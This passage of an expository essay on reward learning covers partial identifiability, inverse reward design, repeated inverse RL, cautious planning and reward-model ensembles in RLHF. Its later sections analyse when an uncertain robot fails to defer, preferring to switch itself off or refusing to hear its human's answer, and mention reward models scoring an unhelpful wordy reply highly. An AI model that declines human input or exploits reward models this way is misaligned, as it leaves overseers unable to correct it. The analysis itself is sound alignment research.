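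If the constant did change, Robbie could have a reason to keep asking. Harriet might tolerate the hum on most days but not when she has guests, and her answers on ordinary days wouldn't tell him what to do when guests arrive. He would then ask because her earlier answers don't cover the new circumstances, not because no amount of data could reveal the constant.

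## Learning in one environment and acting in another

A robot often learns in one environment and acts in another. It might train in a simulator and then work in a real warehouse, or move from one house to another. Reward functions with the same optimal policy in the first environment can have different optimal policies in the second, much as the hum began to matter once Robbie had an off switch. It can then be useful for the robot to ask a question about the reward that had no value during learning.

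### When the odds change

Harriet's last step through the hall ends in a delivery four times in five, and otherwise in a spill. Suppose Robbie has worked out that this step earns her 8 on average. If a delivery earns x and a spill earns y, all he knows is that

0.8x + 0.2y = 8

Now somebody polishes the floor, and the chance of a delivery falls to 60 percent. The step's new average is

L = 0.6x + 0.4y

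and nothing Robbie has learned restricts it. For any L you like, x = 16 − L and y = 4L − 24 satisfy both equations.

| Delivery earns | Spill earns | Average at 80% | Average at 60% | Return by the hall at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 5.4 |
| 12 | −8 | 8 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 16 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| 116 | −424 | 8 | −100 | −90 |

The garden is still worth 8.1, so it remains the best route unless a delivery earns 6 and a spill earns 16, perhaps because the coffee is for a colleague Harriet dislikes. In that case the hall is worth 9. If Robbie considers those rewards and the usual 10 and 0 equally likely, the hall averages 7.2, so he would choose the garden. Knowing the truth would raise his average return to (8.1 + 9)/2 = 8.55, so asking is worth 0.45. Before the polishing, asking was worth nothing because the hall returned 7.2 under either set of rewards.

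The general result is Theorem 4.2 of *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. It covers a robot that learns in one environment and acts in another, where some actions have different transition probabilities. For any choice of numbers L(s, a), one for each action a in state s whose probabilities differ, there is a reward function that has the same average rewards as the true one in the learning environment and an average reward of L(s, a) for each changed action in the new environment.

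The proof repeats the hall calculation for each changed action. The unknowns are the rewards of that action's possible next states. Two equations fix the average of these rewards, one under the old probabilities and one under the new. Two different probability distributions can't be multiples of each other, since each adds up to 1, so the two equations always have a solution. Each action has its own unknowns, so its equations can be solved separately.

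Skalse and colleagues conclude that many data sources are too ambiguous to guarantee anything about a changed environment. This applies to any data that depends on the rewards only through the expected return of each action in each state, including optimal and Boltzmann-rational demonstrations. Noisy comparisons of individual trips don't have this problem, because Harriet can compare a delivery directly with a spill, which reveals x and y.

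The theorem puts no limit on the size of the rewards, which matters a great deal when the dynamics change only slightly. Suppose Robbie is sure that no single reward is above 20 or below −20. Then x must lie between 5 and 15. At a 60 percent chance of delivery, L can be anything from 1 to 11, so the hall can be better than the garden. At 81 percent, L can only be between 7.85 and 8.35, so the garden is always best and Robbie still has no reason to ask. A change in the dynamics therefore gives Robbie a reason to ask only if it is large enough, given the range of rewards he considers possible, to close the gap between the best policy and the alternatives.

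### Simpler rewards, and what potential shaping survives

Skalse and colleagues note that if rewards can depend only on the state and the action, redistribution is impossible and the theorem no longer applies. Harriet would then earn the same for her last step in the hall whether she delivered the coffee or spilled it. A designer can often get the effect of a richer reward function by adding states, such as one for having just spilled the coffee. But the learner may have no data about those states, and ruling out dependence on the next state is a substantive assumption about what Harriet wants.

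Potential shaping, by contrast, leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics, as long as the states, the terminal states and the discount factor stay the same. The potentials cancel along each path, so the probability of each path doesn't matter.

The discount factor does matter, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out. In the left/right example, left beat right by 4 at γ = 0.9, both before and after shaping. If the robot plans with γ = 0.7 instead, left is still better under the original rewards (7 against 5), but right is better under the shaped ones, where right is worth 20 − 14 = 6 and left is worth −12 + 14 = 2.

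There is another catch for learners that use the simpler kind of reward function. They can't store a bonus that depends on the next state, so they store its average, and the average depends on the old odds. Suppose that after a spill Harriet has to take one more step, mopping, before the trip ends. Robbie's learned reward function might be 10 too low for mopping and 1.8 too high for the last step in the hall. With one spill in five, the two errors cancel exactly:

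1.8 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 0

When spills happen two times in five, the hall comes out 1.8 too low. True potential shaping would add a bonus of 9 only when a spill happened, so it would adjust to the new odds automatically. The simpler reward space therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The errors come from one free number per state instead of one for every changed action.

### Terrain missing from training

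*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known experiment on this problem. A designer, Alice, writes a reward function for her robot, Rob, which has to cross a grid to reach a target. Alice expects the grid to contain dirt and grass, and wants Rob to arrive quickly and keep off the grass. She tests her reward function on a map of 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. Rob then has to cross a map where 5 percent of the squares are lava.

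No reward for lava would have changed Rob's behaviour on the first map, so that map can't reveal whether Alice minds lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treat the reward function she wrote as evidence about what she wants. They assume that she is more likely to write a given reward function if the behaviour it produces on her test map is good by her true standards:

P(written | true) ∝ exp(β × expected true return of the resulting behaviour on the test map)

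Bayes' rule then gives Rob a belief in which lava could be worth almost anything that his prior allows.

The researchers ran four versions of the experiment. In two, Rob had a clean indicator for each type of terrain. One of these tested whether he would walk into lava that Alice had forgotten. The other gave him two sensors whose readings matched on the training map but differed on lava, which one read as the target and the other as grass. In the two harder versions, Rob saw only 50 noisy numbers per square and had no indicator for lava. The researchers fitted Alice's rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass either to those raw numbers or to the output of a classifier that covered only her three terrains.

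Robots that treated Alice's reward function as evidence entered lava in a smaller share of runs than robots that took it literally, and they avoided lava reliably when the indicators were clean. All the methods did much worse with the classifier, which labelled each square before Rob evaluated it and so had a fair chance of mistaking at least one lava square for the target.

Rob needed both uncertainty and cautious planning to avoid the lava. He judged each square by the worst of the reward functions he had sampled from his belief. Suppose that crossing some lava is harmless with probability 0.95 and loses 20 units of reward otherwise, and that a detour always loses 2. Crossing loses 1 on average, so a robot that maximises its expected reward will cross, while the cautious robot takes the detour. A robot that could ask Alice first would expect to lose only 0.1, which is 0.9 less than by crossing.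 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise that caution is a crude substitute for asking, because Rob would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason that he avoids lava. They expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key to further progress.

A later method, Active Inverse Reward Design (2019), has the robot ask which of several reward functions would lead to the best behaviour, but only in a single training environment. In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), the robot asks such questions in batches of new environments and plans cautiously in the meantime. In the most relevant run, each batch introduced new terrain features. The robot needed about 40 belief updates to reach the best achievable performance, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. This was a small gridworld study, and a program that knew the true reward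 function answered the questions. The cautious robot sometimes ignored the goal and stayed near its starting point, where it was sure of its rewards.

### When the best policy isn't available

The best policy can become unavailable even if the dynamics of everything else stay the same. Earlier, two reward functions agreed that going left was best but disagreed about the rest:

| | Left | Right | Straight on |
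|---|---|---|---|
| First reward function | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Second reward function | 9 | −100 | 8.9 |

While left is open, Robbie gains nothing by asking. If a fallen tree blocks it, right is best under the first reward function and straight on is best under the second. He would go straight on if the two functions were equally likely, for an average reward of 5.95. Knowing which one is correct would raise that average to 6.95, so asking would gain him 1.

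This can happen if he learned by watching a perfectly optimal person. If he watched a Boltzmann-rational one, and his model of her errors is correct, he already knows how all the policies rank. The tree rules out some policies but doesn't reorder the rest, so he can respond to it without asking.

The ambiguity may still not matter when the best option is lost. If Harriet's garden is closed, the hall gives 7.2, 14.4 or 0 under Robbie's three original candidates. Staying in the kitchen gives 0 under all three, so the hall is never worse and he still has no reason to ask.

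### Watching people in several environments

If differences between environments can make ambiguity matter, they can also help to remove it. Suppose Harriet's errors let Robbie work out the average reward of the last hall step both before and after the polishing. He would then have two equations, 0.8x + 0.2y = 8 and 0.6x + 0.4y = 6, and their only solution is x = 10 and y = 0. (A step with three possible outcomes would need a third floor.)

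In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) model a human who brings one fixed set of intrinsic preferences, such as staying healthy and obeying the law, to every task, from getting coffee to driving to work. Each task adds its own known reward and may have different dynamics. Rewards depend only on the state, and all tasks share the same states and discount factor. They prove that two sets of intrinsic preferences lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible task if and only if they differ by a constant. Unlike the hum, that constant can never affect a decision, because it applies to every state, including any off state.

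If the learner can choose the tasks, it can learn the preferences very quickly. In Amin and colleagues' construction, the human can either stay in a state forever or leave for a reference state where the reward is 0. The learner adds a known bonus or penalty for staying and observes what she does, which shows whether her own reward for that state is above or below a known threshold. Each demonstration halves the remaining range for all the states at once. If the rewards lie between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations narrow each one to a range of about 0.002.

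A learner that can't choose its tasks still makes only a limited number of serious mistakes. In this version, the robot proposes a policy for each task, and the human shows it the right one only if its proposal would lose more than some tolerance ε. The robot keeps track of an ellipsoid that contains all the preferences still consistent with what it has seen, and acts on the point at the centre. Each mistake rules out half of the ellipsoid. With d unknown numbers to learn, the robot makes at most

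2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε)

mistakes, even if an adversary picks the tasks and never stops. For ten unknowns and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is about 1,065. An adversary can always force a number of mistakes roughly proportional to d log(1/ε), so some dependence on d is unavoidable.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that much less variety can be enough if people act according to the maximum-entropy model. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), they and a later group proved that the policies of two people with the same reward function but different discount factors determine that function up to a constant. But the learner has to know both discount factors. If it has them wrong, the true reward function may not be among those that fit the policies. Policies from two sufficiently different sets of dynamics also determine the reward function up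 to a constant.

These results assume perfect data, and a learner with slightly imperfect data can still infer a badly wrong reward function. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an earlier paper by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, gives an example with two states, where the person wants to be in state 1. In the first environment, her actions have no effect on where she goes next. In the second, one action in one state has a very slight effect. This pair of environments satisfies the condition for identifying her reward function, but she behaves almost the same whatever she wants, so a reward function with the opposite sign fits nearly as well. A robot that adopted it would do very badly in an environment where actions had a larger effect.

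It therefore helps to choose the environments well. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let a learner pick the environments in which an expert gives demonstrations. The learner first tries each environment, then concentrates on those that would reveal the most about the parts of the reward function it is still unsure of. In one test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that cycled through the mazes did after 100. The faster learner often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that she was indifferent between all the other squares.

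Villin and colleagues also prove a limit on how well such a learner can do in a new environment. Its loss there has two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds of demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward function that matter in the new environment but could not be learned from any of the training environments, so more demonstrations in those environments never reduce it. In another of their tests, on 1,000 unseen environments, a learner that had watched 100 demonstrations in a single environment had a worst-case loss of 0.18, compared with 0.03 for one that had chosen from ten diverse environments.

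### Could new situations keep a learner asking?

New situations support the hopeful argument better than permanent ambiguity does, because the world keeps changing and each change might give Robbie a fresh reason to ask. But Amin and colleagues show that variety alone isn't enough. If Harriet's preferences are a fixed list of weights on a fixed list of features, even an endless supply of new tasks can surprise the robot into serious mistakes only a limited number of times. The robot could still make one of those mistakes on its millionth task.

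The learner would keep having questions to ask only if new situations kept introducing things whose value the earlier data did not determine, as lava does. In the formula above, d would have to keep growing. That seems plausible for a machine in a world where people keep inventing things, though how fast d would grow is an empirical question. A capable learner may also need fewer questions than the number of new features suggests. It could use people's dislike of fire to guess that they dislike lava, or read what they have written about volcanoes.

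The robot also has a reason to ask only if its hypotheses disagree about what to do. If Rob thinks that the penalty for lava is either 5 or 20 and the penalty for the detour is 2, he should take the detour without asking. Since the old data contain nothing about lava, any disagreement must come from his prior. A designer who gives every unfamiliar feature a weight of exactly zero removes the reason to ask, as a badly chosen anchor did with the hum.

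The robot in Amin and colleagues' model proposes a policy and learns when the human objects. This is fine if she can check the policy before the robot acts on it. If she sees only the result, she can't object to a route through lava until the lava has destroyed the robot. To ask beforehand, the robot has to recognise that it is relying on something its data never covered. The second part of the loss in Villin and colleagues' theorem suggests one way to do this, although they don't propose it. A robot that knows the dynamics of both the old environments and the new one could estimate how much its choice depends on aspects of the reward function that the old environments couldn't reveal, and ask the human when it depends on them heavily.

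That would work only if the robot's description of the world can represent the new thing. In the classifier version of Lavaland, Rob received every lava square labelled as dirt, grass or target. If a square was labelled "target", he had no reason to ask about it.

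## Unknown scale and zero point when hypotheses disagree

Robbie lost little by not knowing the scale or zero point of Harriet's rewards as long as one policy was best under every reward function he considered. If he is also unsure which policy is best, the scale can affect what he should do. The zero point can also affect it if he plans cautiously, as Rob did in Lavaland.

### A second doubt makes the scale matter

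Suppose Robbie can spend an afternoon either repairing Harriet's bicycle or weeding her garden. He thinks she is equally likely to be a cyclist who doesn't care about the garden or a gardener who doesn't care about the bicycle. The repair is worth 1 to the cyclist. The weeding is worth k to the gardener, and Robbie thinks k is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2.

| | Repair | Weeding |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 1 | 0 |
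| Gardener, k = 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gardener, k = 2 | 0 | 2 |

The repair has an expected value of 0.5. Since k averages 1.25, the weeding has an expected value of 0.625, so Robbie should weed. Suppose he could learn k without learning whether she is a cyclist or a gardener. If k is 0.5, the weeding is worth 0.25 on average, so he would do the repair instead, which is worth 0.5. If k is 2, the weeding is worth 1 on average, so he would still weed. Learning k therefore raises his expected value from 0.625 to 0.75.

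If he knew she was a gardener, learning k would be worth nothing, because he would weed regardless of its value. It would also be worth nothing if he were nearly sure she was a cyclist. If p is the probability that she cycles, he should weed when k is greater than p/(1 − p). If k is either 0.5 or 2, learning which can change his choice only if p is between one third and two thirds.

Robbie's uncertainty about k gives him no extra reason to ask Harriet which job she wants. If he asks, he expects ½ × 1 + ½ × 1.25 = 1.125, which is 0.5 more than he expects from weeding at once. He would also gain exactly 0.5 by asking if he knew for certain that k was 1.25.

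The doubt that makes k useful is also unlikely to last. If Harriet always picks the best job, her choices will never reveal k, but as soon as Robbie sees her oiling her chain, he knows which job to do and no longer needs to know k.

### Is there a right answer about k?

Even choices between lotteries don't determine the scale of a person's utilities, so the gardener with k = 0.5 and the gardener with k = 2 would make the same choice in every situation. It is hard to see what Robbie would learn from being told that k was 2.

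He could give k a meaning by finding something that matters equally to the cyclist and the gardener, such as a cup of coffee. Then k measures how many coffees Harriet would give up for the weeding if she gardens, relative to how many she would give up for the repair if she cycles. This seems reasonable when the hypotheses differ about one small thing and agree about the rest of her life. He could also use her error rate to set the scale. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational gardener would choose the weeding 88 percent of the time if k were 2, and 62 percent of the time if it were 0.5. But her choices can't test the first method's assumption that coffee matters equally to both possible Harriets, or the second's assumption that both have the same β.

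Philosophers have the same problem with moral theories, which may share no common scale. One response, in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023), is to treat the choice as an election in which the actions are the candidates and the theories are the voters, with each vote weighted by the probability that the theory is correct. A large k produces the fanaticism in the title. If k were 1,000, Robbie should weed even if he were 99 percent sure that Harriet never went into the garden.

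To prevent this, *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) adopts variance voting, a method proposed by the philosophers William MacAskill and Owen Cotton-Barratt. The method rescales each theory's values so that they have the same variance across the available options. This is meant to make a theory's influence depend on how probable it is, not on how large its numbers are. For an agent that acts over many steps, the paper divides by the average variance over those steps.

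With the two jobs, variance voting removes k. After rescaling, the cyclist prefers the repair by as much as the gardener prefers the weeding, so at even odds Robbie is indifferent. Learning k would then gain him nothing. The 0.125 he gained earlier by learning k depended on treating the scale as a fact about Harriet.

One drawback of variance voting, which the paper acknowledges, is that an option nobody would choose can change the ranking of the others. Suppose Robbie is 55 percent sure that Harriet is a cyclist. If the two jobs are the only options, he should do the repair. Now add the option of selling her bicycle, which is worth −10 to the cyclist and 0 to the gardener. The cyclist's values now vary much more, so rescaling shrinks the difference between the repair and the weeding from 2 to about 0.2. For the gardener the difference is about 2.1, so Robbie should now do the weeding.

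Variance voting has the Pareto property, which means that if every theory ranks one action above another, so does the combined ranking. This is why an unknown scale is harmless on its own. A policy that is best under every reward function still has the highest weighted sum, whatever positive number multiplies each function.

*Accounting for Context* (2026) identifies a class of methods that can violate the principle. In these methods, the context can change the probabilities of the theories arbitrarily, and one action can outrank another because one theory scores it higher than a different theory scores the alternative. Such comparisons also cause problems for cautious robots.

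### Worst-case planning and the zero point

For a robot that maximises its expected return, the zero point doesn't matter even when the hypotheses disagree. Suppose we add 100 to the value of every option if Harriet is a gardener. At even odds, this raises the average of every option by 50, so the best one stays the same. (The constant has to apply to every option, which is where the humming motor and the off switch caused trouble.)

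In an appendix to *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that having a robot plan directly for the worst case can give poor results, because the plan depends on which feature values happen to count as zero.

Suppose action a₁ is better than a₂ by 5 under one hypothesis and worse by 1 under another. The robot knows only these differences, so the designer has to decide what counts as zero.

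| Action set to zero | Values of a₁ | Values of a₂ | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₂ | 5 or −1 | 0 or 0 | a₂ |
| a₁ | 0 or 0 | −5 or 1 | a₁ |

The robot picks whichever action the designer has set to zero, unless the other is better under every hypothesis. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this clearly undesirable because a feature's zero point is usually arbitrary. They instead compare each path with a reference, and they tried three references.

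A robot can use its initial state as the zero point, so that staying put is worth the same under every hypothesis. It then tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure of its rewards. It can instead use the average features of the behaviour that the written reward function produced in training, so that it falls back on similar behaviour. A third option is to subtract a number for each reward function that reflects how much reward was available overall, which favours paths that compare well with the alternatives under every hypothesis.

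The training features worked best as the reference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the test maps and the training map. Even with lava present, Rob could usually find a path like the ones he already knew. They expect the right reference to depend on the situation. That seems correct to me, and it means a designer has to choose what the robot will do when it is uncertain.

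With policy-invariant ambiguity, the designer doesn't have to choose, because a policy that is optimal under every hypothesis always has the best worst case. To prove this, let π* be that policy and let j be the hypothesis under which its return is lowest. Any other policy π returns at most as much as π* under j, and the worst case of π can't be better than its return under j:

min J(π*) = Jⱼ(π*) ≥ Jⱼ(π) ≥ min J(π)

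Here min is the minimum over hypotheses. The proof still works if each hypothesis has its own scale and added constant, because neither changes which policies are optimal.

It does require the robot to judge each policy by its whole return. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested a version that takes the worst reward at each step, so that different steps can use different reward functions. This version was substantially more robust in their experiments, and the choice between the two versions mattered more than the choice of reference. They think this is because the robot worked from a limited sample of reward functions. Judging steps separately only required some reward function in the sample to penalise each bad type of terrain, while judging whole paths required a single reward function to penalise them all.

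But a robot that judges steps separately can reject a policy that is best under every hypothesis. In the left/right example, left gives rewards of 0 and then 10, right gives 5 and then 0, and γ is 0.9. Suppose the other hypothesis is a potential shaping of these rewards, with a potential of −10 in state A and zero everywhere else. Left then gives −9 and then 20, while right is unchanged. Left still returns 9 and right still returns 5, so the ambiguity doesn't affect any policy's return. But a robot that takes the lower reward at each step values left at −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0 and right at 5. It therefore goes right and gets a return 4 lower than left's.

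### Penalising variance

A robot can also be cautious by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from its average estimate:

score = mean − λ × variance

The number λ sets how cautious the rule is. Liampas built a planner that could apply either this rule or a worst-case rule to one state at a time.

Suppose option a pays 10 under one hypothesis and 2 under the other, the two hypotheses are equally likely, and option b pays 1 under both. The ambiguity is policy-invariant because a is better under either hypothesis. Option a has mean 6 and variance 16, so with λ = 0.5 it scores 6 − 0.5 × 16 = −2. Option b has no variance and scores 1. The robot therefore picks b, as it would for any λ above 5/16.

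The worst-case rule would have chosen a, since 2 is more than 1. The variance penalty goes wrong because it penalizes payoffs above the average as much as those below it. Here 10 is as far above the average as 2 is below it, so both add equally to the penalty. If a paid 2 under both hypotheses, it would score 2 and the robot would choose it, but raising one of those payoffs to 10 makes the robot reject it.

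The zero point matters here too. If we measure everything relative to a, then a is always worth 0 and b is worth −9 or −1. Option b now scores −5 − 8 = −13, so the robot picks a, even though nothing about the two options has changed.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both kinds of caution from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can replace the robot's belief about the reward with a gloomier one, but pays more the further the new belief is from the original. The robot then scores an option by

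−T log E[exp(−r/T)]

where r is the uncertain reward and T sets the adversary's costs. (The paper calls it β, but it has nothing to do with Harriet's errors.) If T is very large, the adversary can't afford to change anything, and the score is the mean. As T approaches zero, it becomes the worst case. If the belief is Gaussian, the score is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2T.

A penalty weight of 0.5 corresponds to T = 1. The full formula then gives option a about 2.69 instead of −2, so the robot accepts it. The formula never ranks an option below one that is worse under every hypothesis, because raising any possible reward raises the score. The variance penalty loses this property when the belief isn't Gaussian. Hahami and colleagues illustrate this with ten reward models, eight of which give a suspicious answer a high score while two flag it. With a small T, the variance penalty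 gives the answer a lower score than any of the ten models do, and no weighted average of their scores could be that low.

They still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small samples, because a handful of models can't show the shape of the distribution. With five models, even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71 percent. That is a fair practical reason, but it doesn't solve the problem with options a and b.

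The same paper derives a formula with the opposite sign, in which uncertainty raises the score. For option a, the score is about 9.31. The robot's beliefs are the same under both formulas, so the designer's choice of formula determines whether uncertainty makes the robot cautious or bold.

### Reward models that agree on the ranking but not the score

Developers of language models run into the zero-point problem in practice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to a prompt, and a reward model learns to score responses from these comparisons. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The usual assumption is that people prefer response y₁ to y₂ with probability

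P(y₁ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing, because only their difference appears here. People compare responses to the same prompt, so the constant can differ between prompts. The constant is harmless with a single reward model that scores one response at a time.

It matters when developers train several reward models, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, note that if the models settle on different constants, the minimum and the median of their scores are "meaningless". For example, suppose one reward model scores y₁ above y₂ by 1 and another scores it below y₂ by 1. We can then add 10 to all of the second model's scores for this prompt:

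| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 3 | −5 | −1 | −5 | −9 |
| y₂ | 2 | −4 | −1 | −4 | −5.5 |
| y₁, after adding 10 to model 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| y₂, after adding 10 to model 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The means are tied before and after the change. But both cautious rules favour y₂ before it and y₁ after it, even though no comparison could reveal the change. The minimum comes from whichever model has the lower constant.

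If both models had scored y₁ 1 point higher than y₂, the constants would have lowered both responses' scores equally, and every rule would have selected y₁. An unknown constant for each prompt is therefore another ambiguity that is harmless unless the hypotheses disagree.

Eisenstein and colleagues fix this by adding a small penalty during training that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero. The scores in the table would become 0.5 and −0.5 for one model and −0.5 and 0.5 for the other, and all three rules would tie. Like the reference points for Rob, this is a convention, and it sets zero at the average score of the compared responses. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways to measure a reward model's uncertainty, calls this centring a crucial step that people often overlook. Without it, the models' scores can have large standard deviations that have little to do with what people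 prefer.

Uncentred scores could also lead a system to request unnecessary comparisons. *RewardUQ* counts a prediction as unconfident if the ranges of plausible scores for the two responses overlap, and such uncertainty can be used to decide which comparisons to show people. Suppose one model gives responses y₁ and y₂ scores of 3 and 2, and another gives them −4 and −5. Both models predict that 73 percent of people will prefer y₁. But if the ranges extend one standard deviation, or about 4.95, either side of the average scores, they overlap almost completely, and the implied probability that people prefer y₁ could be almost anything between 0 and 1. A system that relied on these ranges would ask people to compare the two responses, although its models already agree on the answer.

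Not all disagreement between reward models is of this kind. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten scoring heads on top of one language model, using the same data for each. The variance of the ten scores for a single response averaged more than 4. To see whether the heads differed only by constants, the researchers also looked at the difference between the preferred and the rejected response, where any constant cancels. Its variance was substantial too, so the heads disagreed about how much better one response was than the other. (A difference in scale would also produce this, and wouldn't change which response is better.)

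Banerjee and colleagues then fine-tuned language models with a method that keeps them closer to their original behaviour where the heads disagree more. With GPT-2, 5 percent of the fine-tuned models did worse than the original, compared with 29 percent under the standard method, and the average reward was statistically the same. This is good evidence that caution can help. But the method uses the variance of the raw scores, so if the heads' scores on a prompt differed only by constants, it would still keep the model closer to its original behaviour on that prompt, even though every head ranked the responses identically.

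In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, reward models that were about equally accurate on familiar data often disagreed about which response was best. Two models with different pretraining seeds picked different winners out of 16 responses more than half the time, so the ambiguity was relevant to the decision. Ensembles made the results more robust but couldn't catch errors that all the models shared. In one case, every model gave a good score to a wordy reply that didn't answer the question, so there was no disagreement to make the system cautious.

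### Would a cautious robot ask?

This kind of caution doesn't necessarily give a robot a reason to defer. If the robot that rejected option a because of its variance asks Harriet to choose between a and b, she will always choose a. Asking therefore yields 10 or 2, just as taking a does, and also scores −2. The robot prefers to take b without asking, and Harriet ends up with the option that is worse for her under both hypotheses.

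Worst-case planning gives a robot no positive incentive to defer in the off-switch game either. Robbie thinks the hotel is worth between −40 and 60 to Harriet. The worst case is −40 if he books at once and 0 if he switches himself off. If he proposes the booking and waits, Harriet stops it whenever it is bad for her, so the worst case is also 0. He is therefore indifferent between waiting and switching himself off, whereas a robot that maximises expected value gains 8 by waiting. If Robbie thinks there is any chance that Harriet will approve a bad booking by mistake, he strictly prefers to switch himself off.

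This result also depends on the zero point. Suppose we set the best option to zero under each hypothesis, so that every other option's score is minus its regret. Booking could then lose up to 40 and switching off up to 60, but waiting for a rational Harriet loses nothing, so waiting is 40 better than the best direct option. With this zero point, asking is also worth nothing when one policy is best under every hypothesis, since that policy has no regret. But this choice of zero point does not fix the scale. In the case of a₁ and a₂, the robot would choose a₁, because it risks losing 1 instead of 5. If we multiplied the rewards by 10 under the hypothesis that favours a₂, it would choose a₂.

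I think this sort of caution is a reason to defer, rather than an artefact, when some option is worse than another under a hypothesis that the robot takes seriously, as crossing the lava was for Rob. A simple check is to add a constant to the value of every option under each hypothesis, using a different constant for each hypothesis. This leaves Harriet's preferences between the options unchanged, so if the robot's choice changes, the choice depended on the zero point.

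Neth argues that deference isn't guaranteed, in part because some cautious robots would refuse Harriet's answer even though it was free and would probably help. The argument that free information never hurts assumes that the robot maximises expected utility, and Neth considers alternatives that designers might prefer. One is the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, which allows an agent to give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Such an agent may avoid evidence because it might be misleading.

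Suppose an action is worth 10 or −10 to Harriet, at even odds, and Robbie mishears her answer one time in five. Robbie scores each option by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Acting at once scores −10 + 0.5² × 20 = −5, and switching off scores 0.

If he proposes the action and does what he hears, he gets 10 with probability 0.4, 0 with probability 0.5 and −10 with probability 0.1. This scores

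−10 + 0.9² × 10 + 0.4² × 10 = −0.3

so he would rather switch himself off without asking. Yet if he did hear a yes, he would be 80 percent sure that the action was good. Acting would then score −10 + 0.8² × 20 = 2.8, and he would go ahead. He refuses to listen because he can foresee that he would act on the answer, and from where he stands now, the one-in-ten chance of a bad mistake outweighs the likely benefit. A robot that maximised expected value would gain 3 by asking. If Robbie could hear Harriet perfectly, asking would score 2.5 and he would ask too.

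Neth adds that robots whose beliefs are ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers can also have reason to avoid information. Neth accepts that it is reasonable to say designers shouldn't build such robots, but points out that many people are averse to risk and may want machines that act for them to be the same.

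## Learners that ask only about what affects behaviour

Human answers are expensive, so researchers in active reward learning build systems that select which questions to ask. If a question is worthless when every reward hypothesis has the same optimal policy, a learner that skips such questions should find a good policy with fewer answers. Several experiments have tested this prediction.

### Asking whatever reduces uncertainty the most

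The older rule is to ask the question that should most reduce the learner's uncertainty about the reward function. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The expected information gain of a question is

I = H(belief now) − E[H(belief after the answer)]

Suppose Robbie thinks a delivery is equally likely to be worth 10 or 20 to Harriet. Separately, he thinks there is a 10 percent chance that stepping into the garden is worth −5 to her. He can ask her about either:

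| Question | Information gain | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is a delivery worth 10 or 20? | 1 bit | 0 |
| Do you dislike the garden? | 0.47 bits | 0.365 |

The garden is his best route whatever a delivery is worth. But there is a one-in-ten chance that she dislikes the garden, in which case the hall is better by 3.65 on average. Under the older rule, he asks about the coffee first. This wastes only one question here, but a reward function with hundreds of parameters can have many that don't affect the choice of policy.

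The older rule can still be much better than asking at random. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) used it to choose 20 questions for a simulated designer from whose answers the learner had to narrow down a million candidate reward functions. Their learner did substantially better in new environments than one that asked random questions. They calculated a question's information gain as the unpredictability of the answer minus the part due to noise, so that the learner wouldn't ask a question merely because the human would answer it erratically.

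Learners that leave out this correction can get stuck. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) test an earlier method that requests demonstrations from wherever the human's actions are hardest to predict. Their gridworld includes a "jail" that the agent can never leave. Every action in the jail is equally good, so a Boltzmann-rational human acts at random there. Her actions stay unpredictable however many demonstrations the learner sees, so it can keep requesting more from the jail forever.

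In 2020 Nils Wilde and colleagues proposed choosing questions by regret instead. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, explain how this works. The learner looks for two plausible reward functions, A and B, and shows the human the best trajectory under each. It picks the pair with the highest score:

P(A) × P(B) × (loss under A from following B's best trajectory + loss under B from following A's)

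If A and B share a best trajectory, both losses are zero and so is the score. A learner that uses this rule therefore doesn't ask about policy-invariant ambiguity, but it must be able to find the best trajectory for any reward function it considers.

### Information Directed Reward Learning

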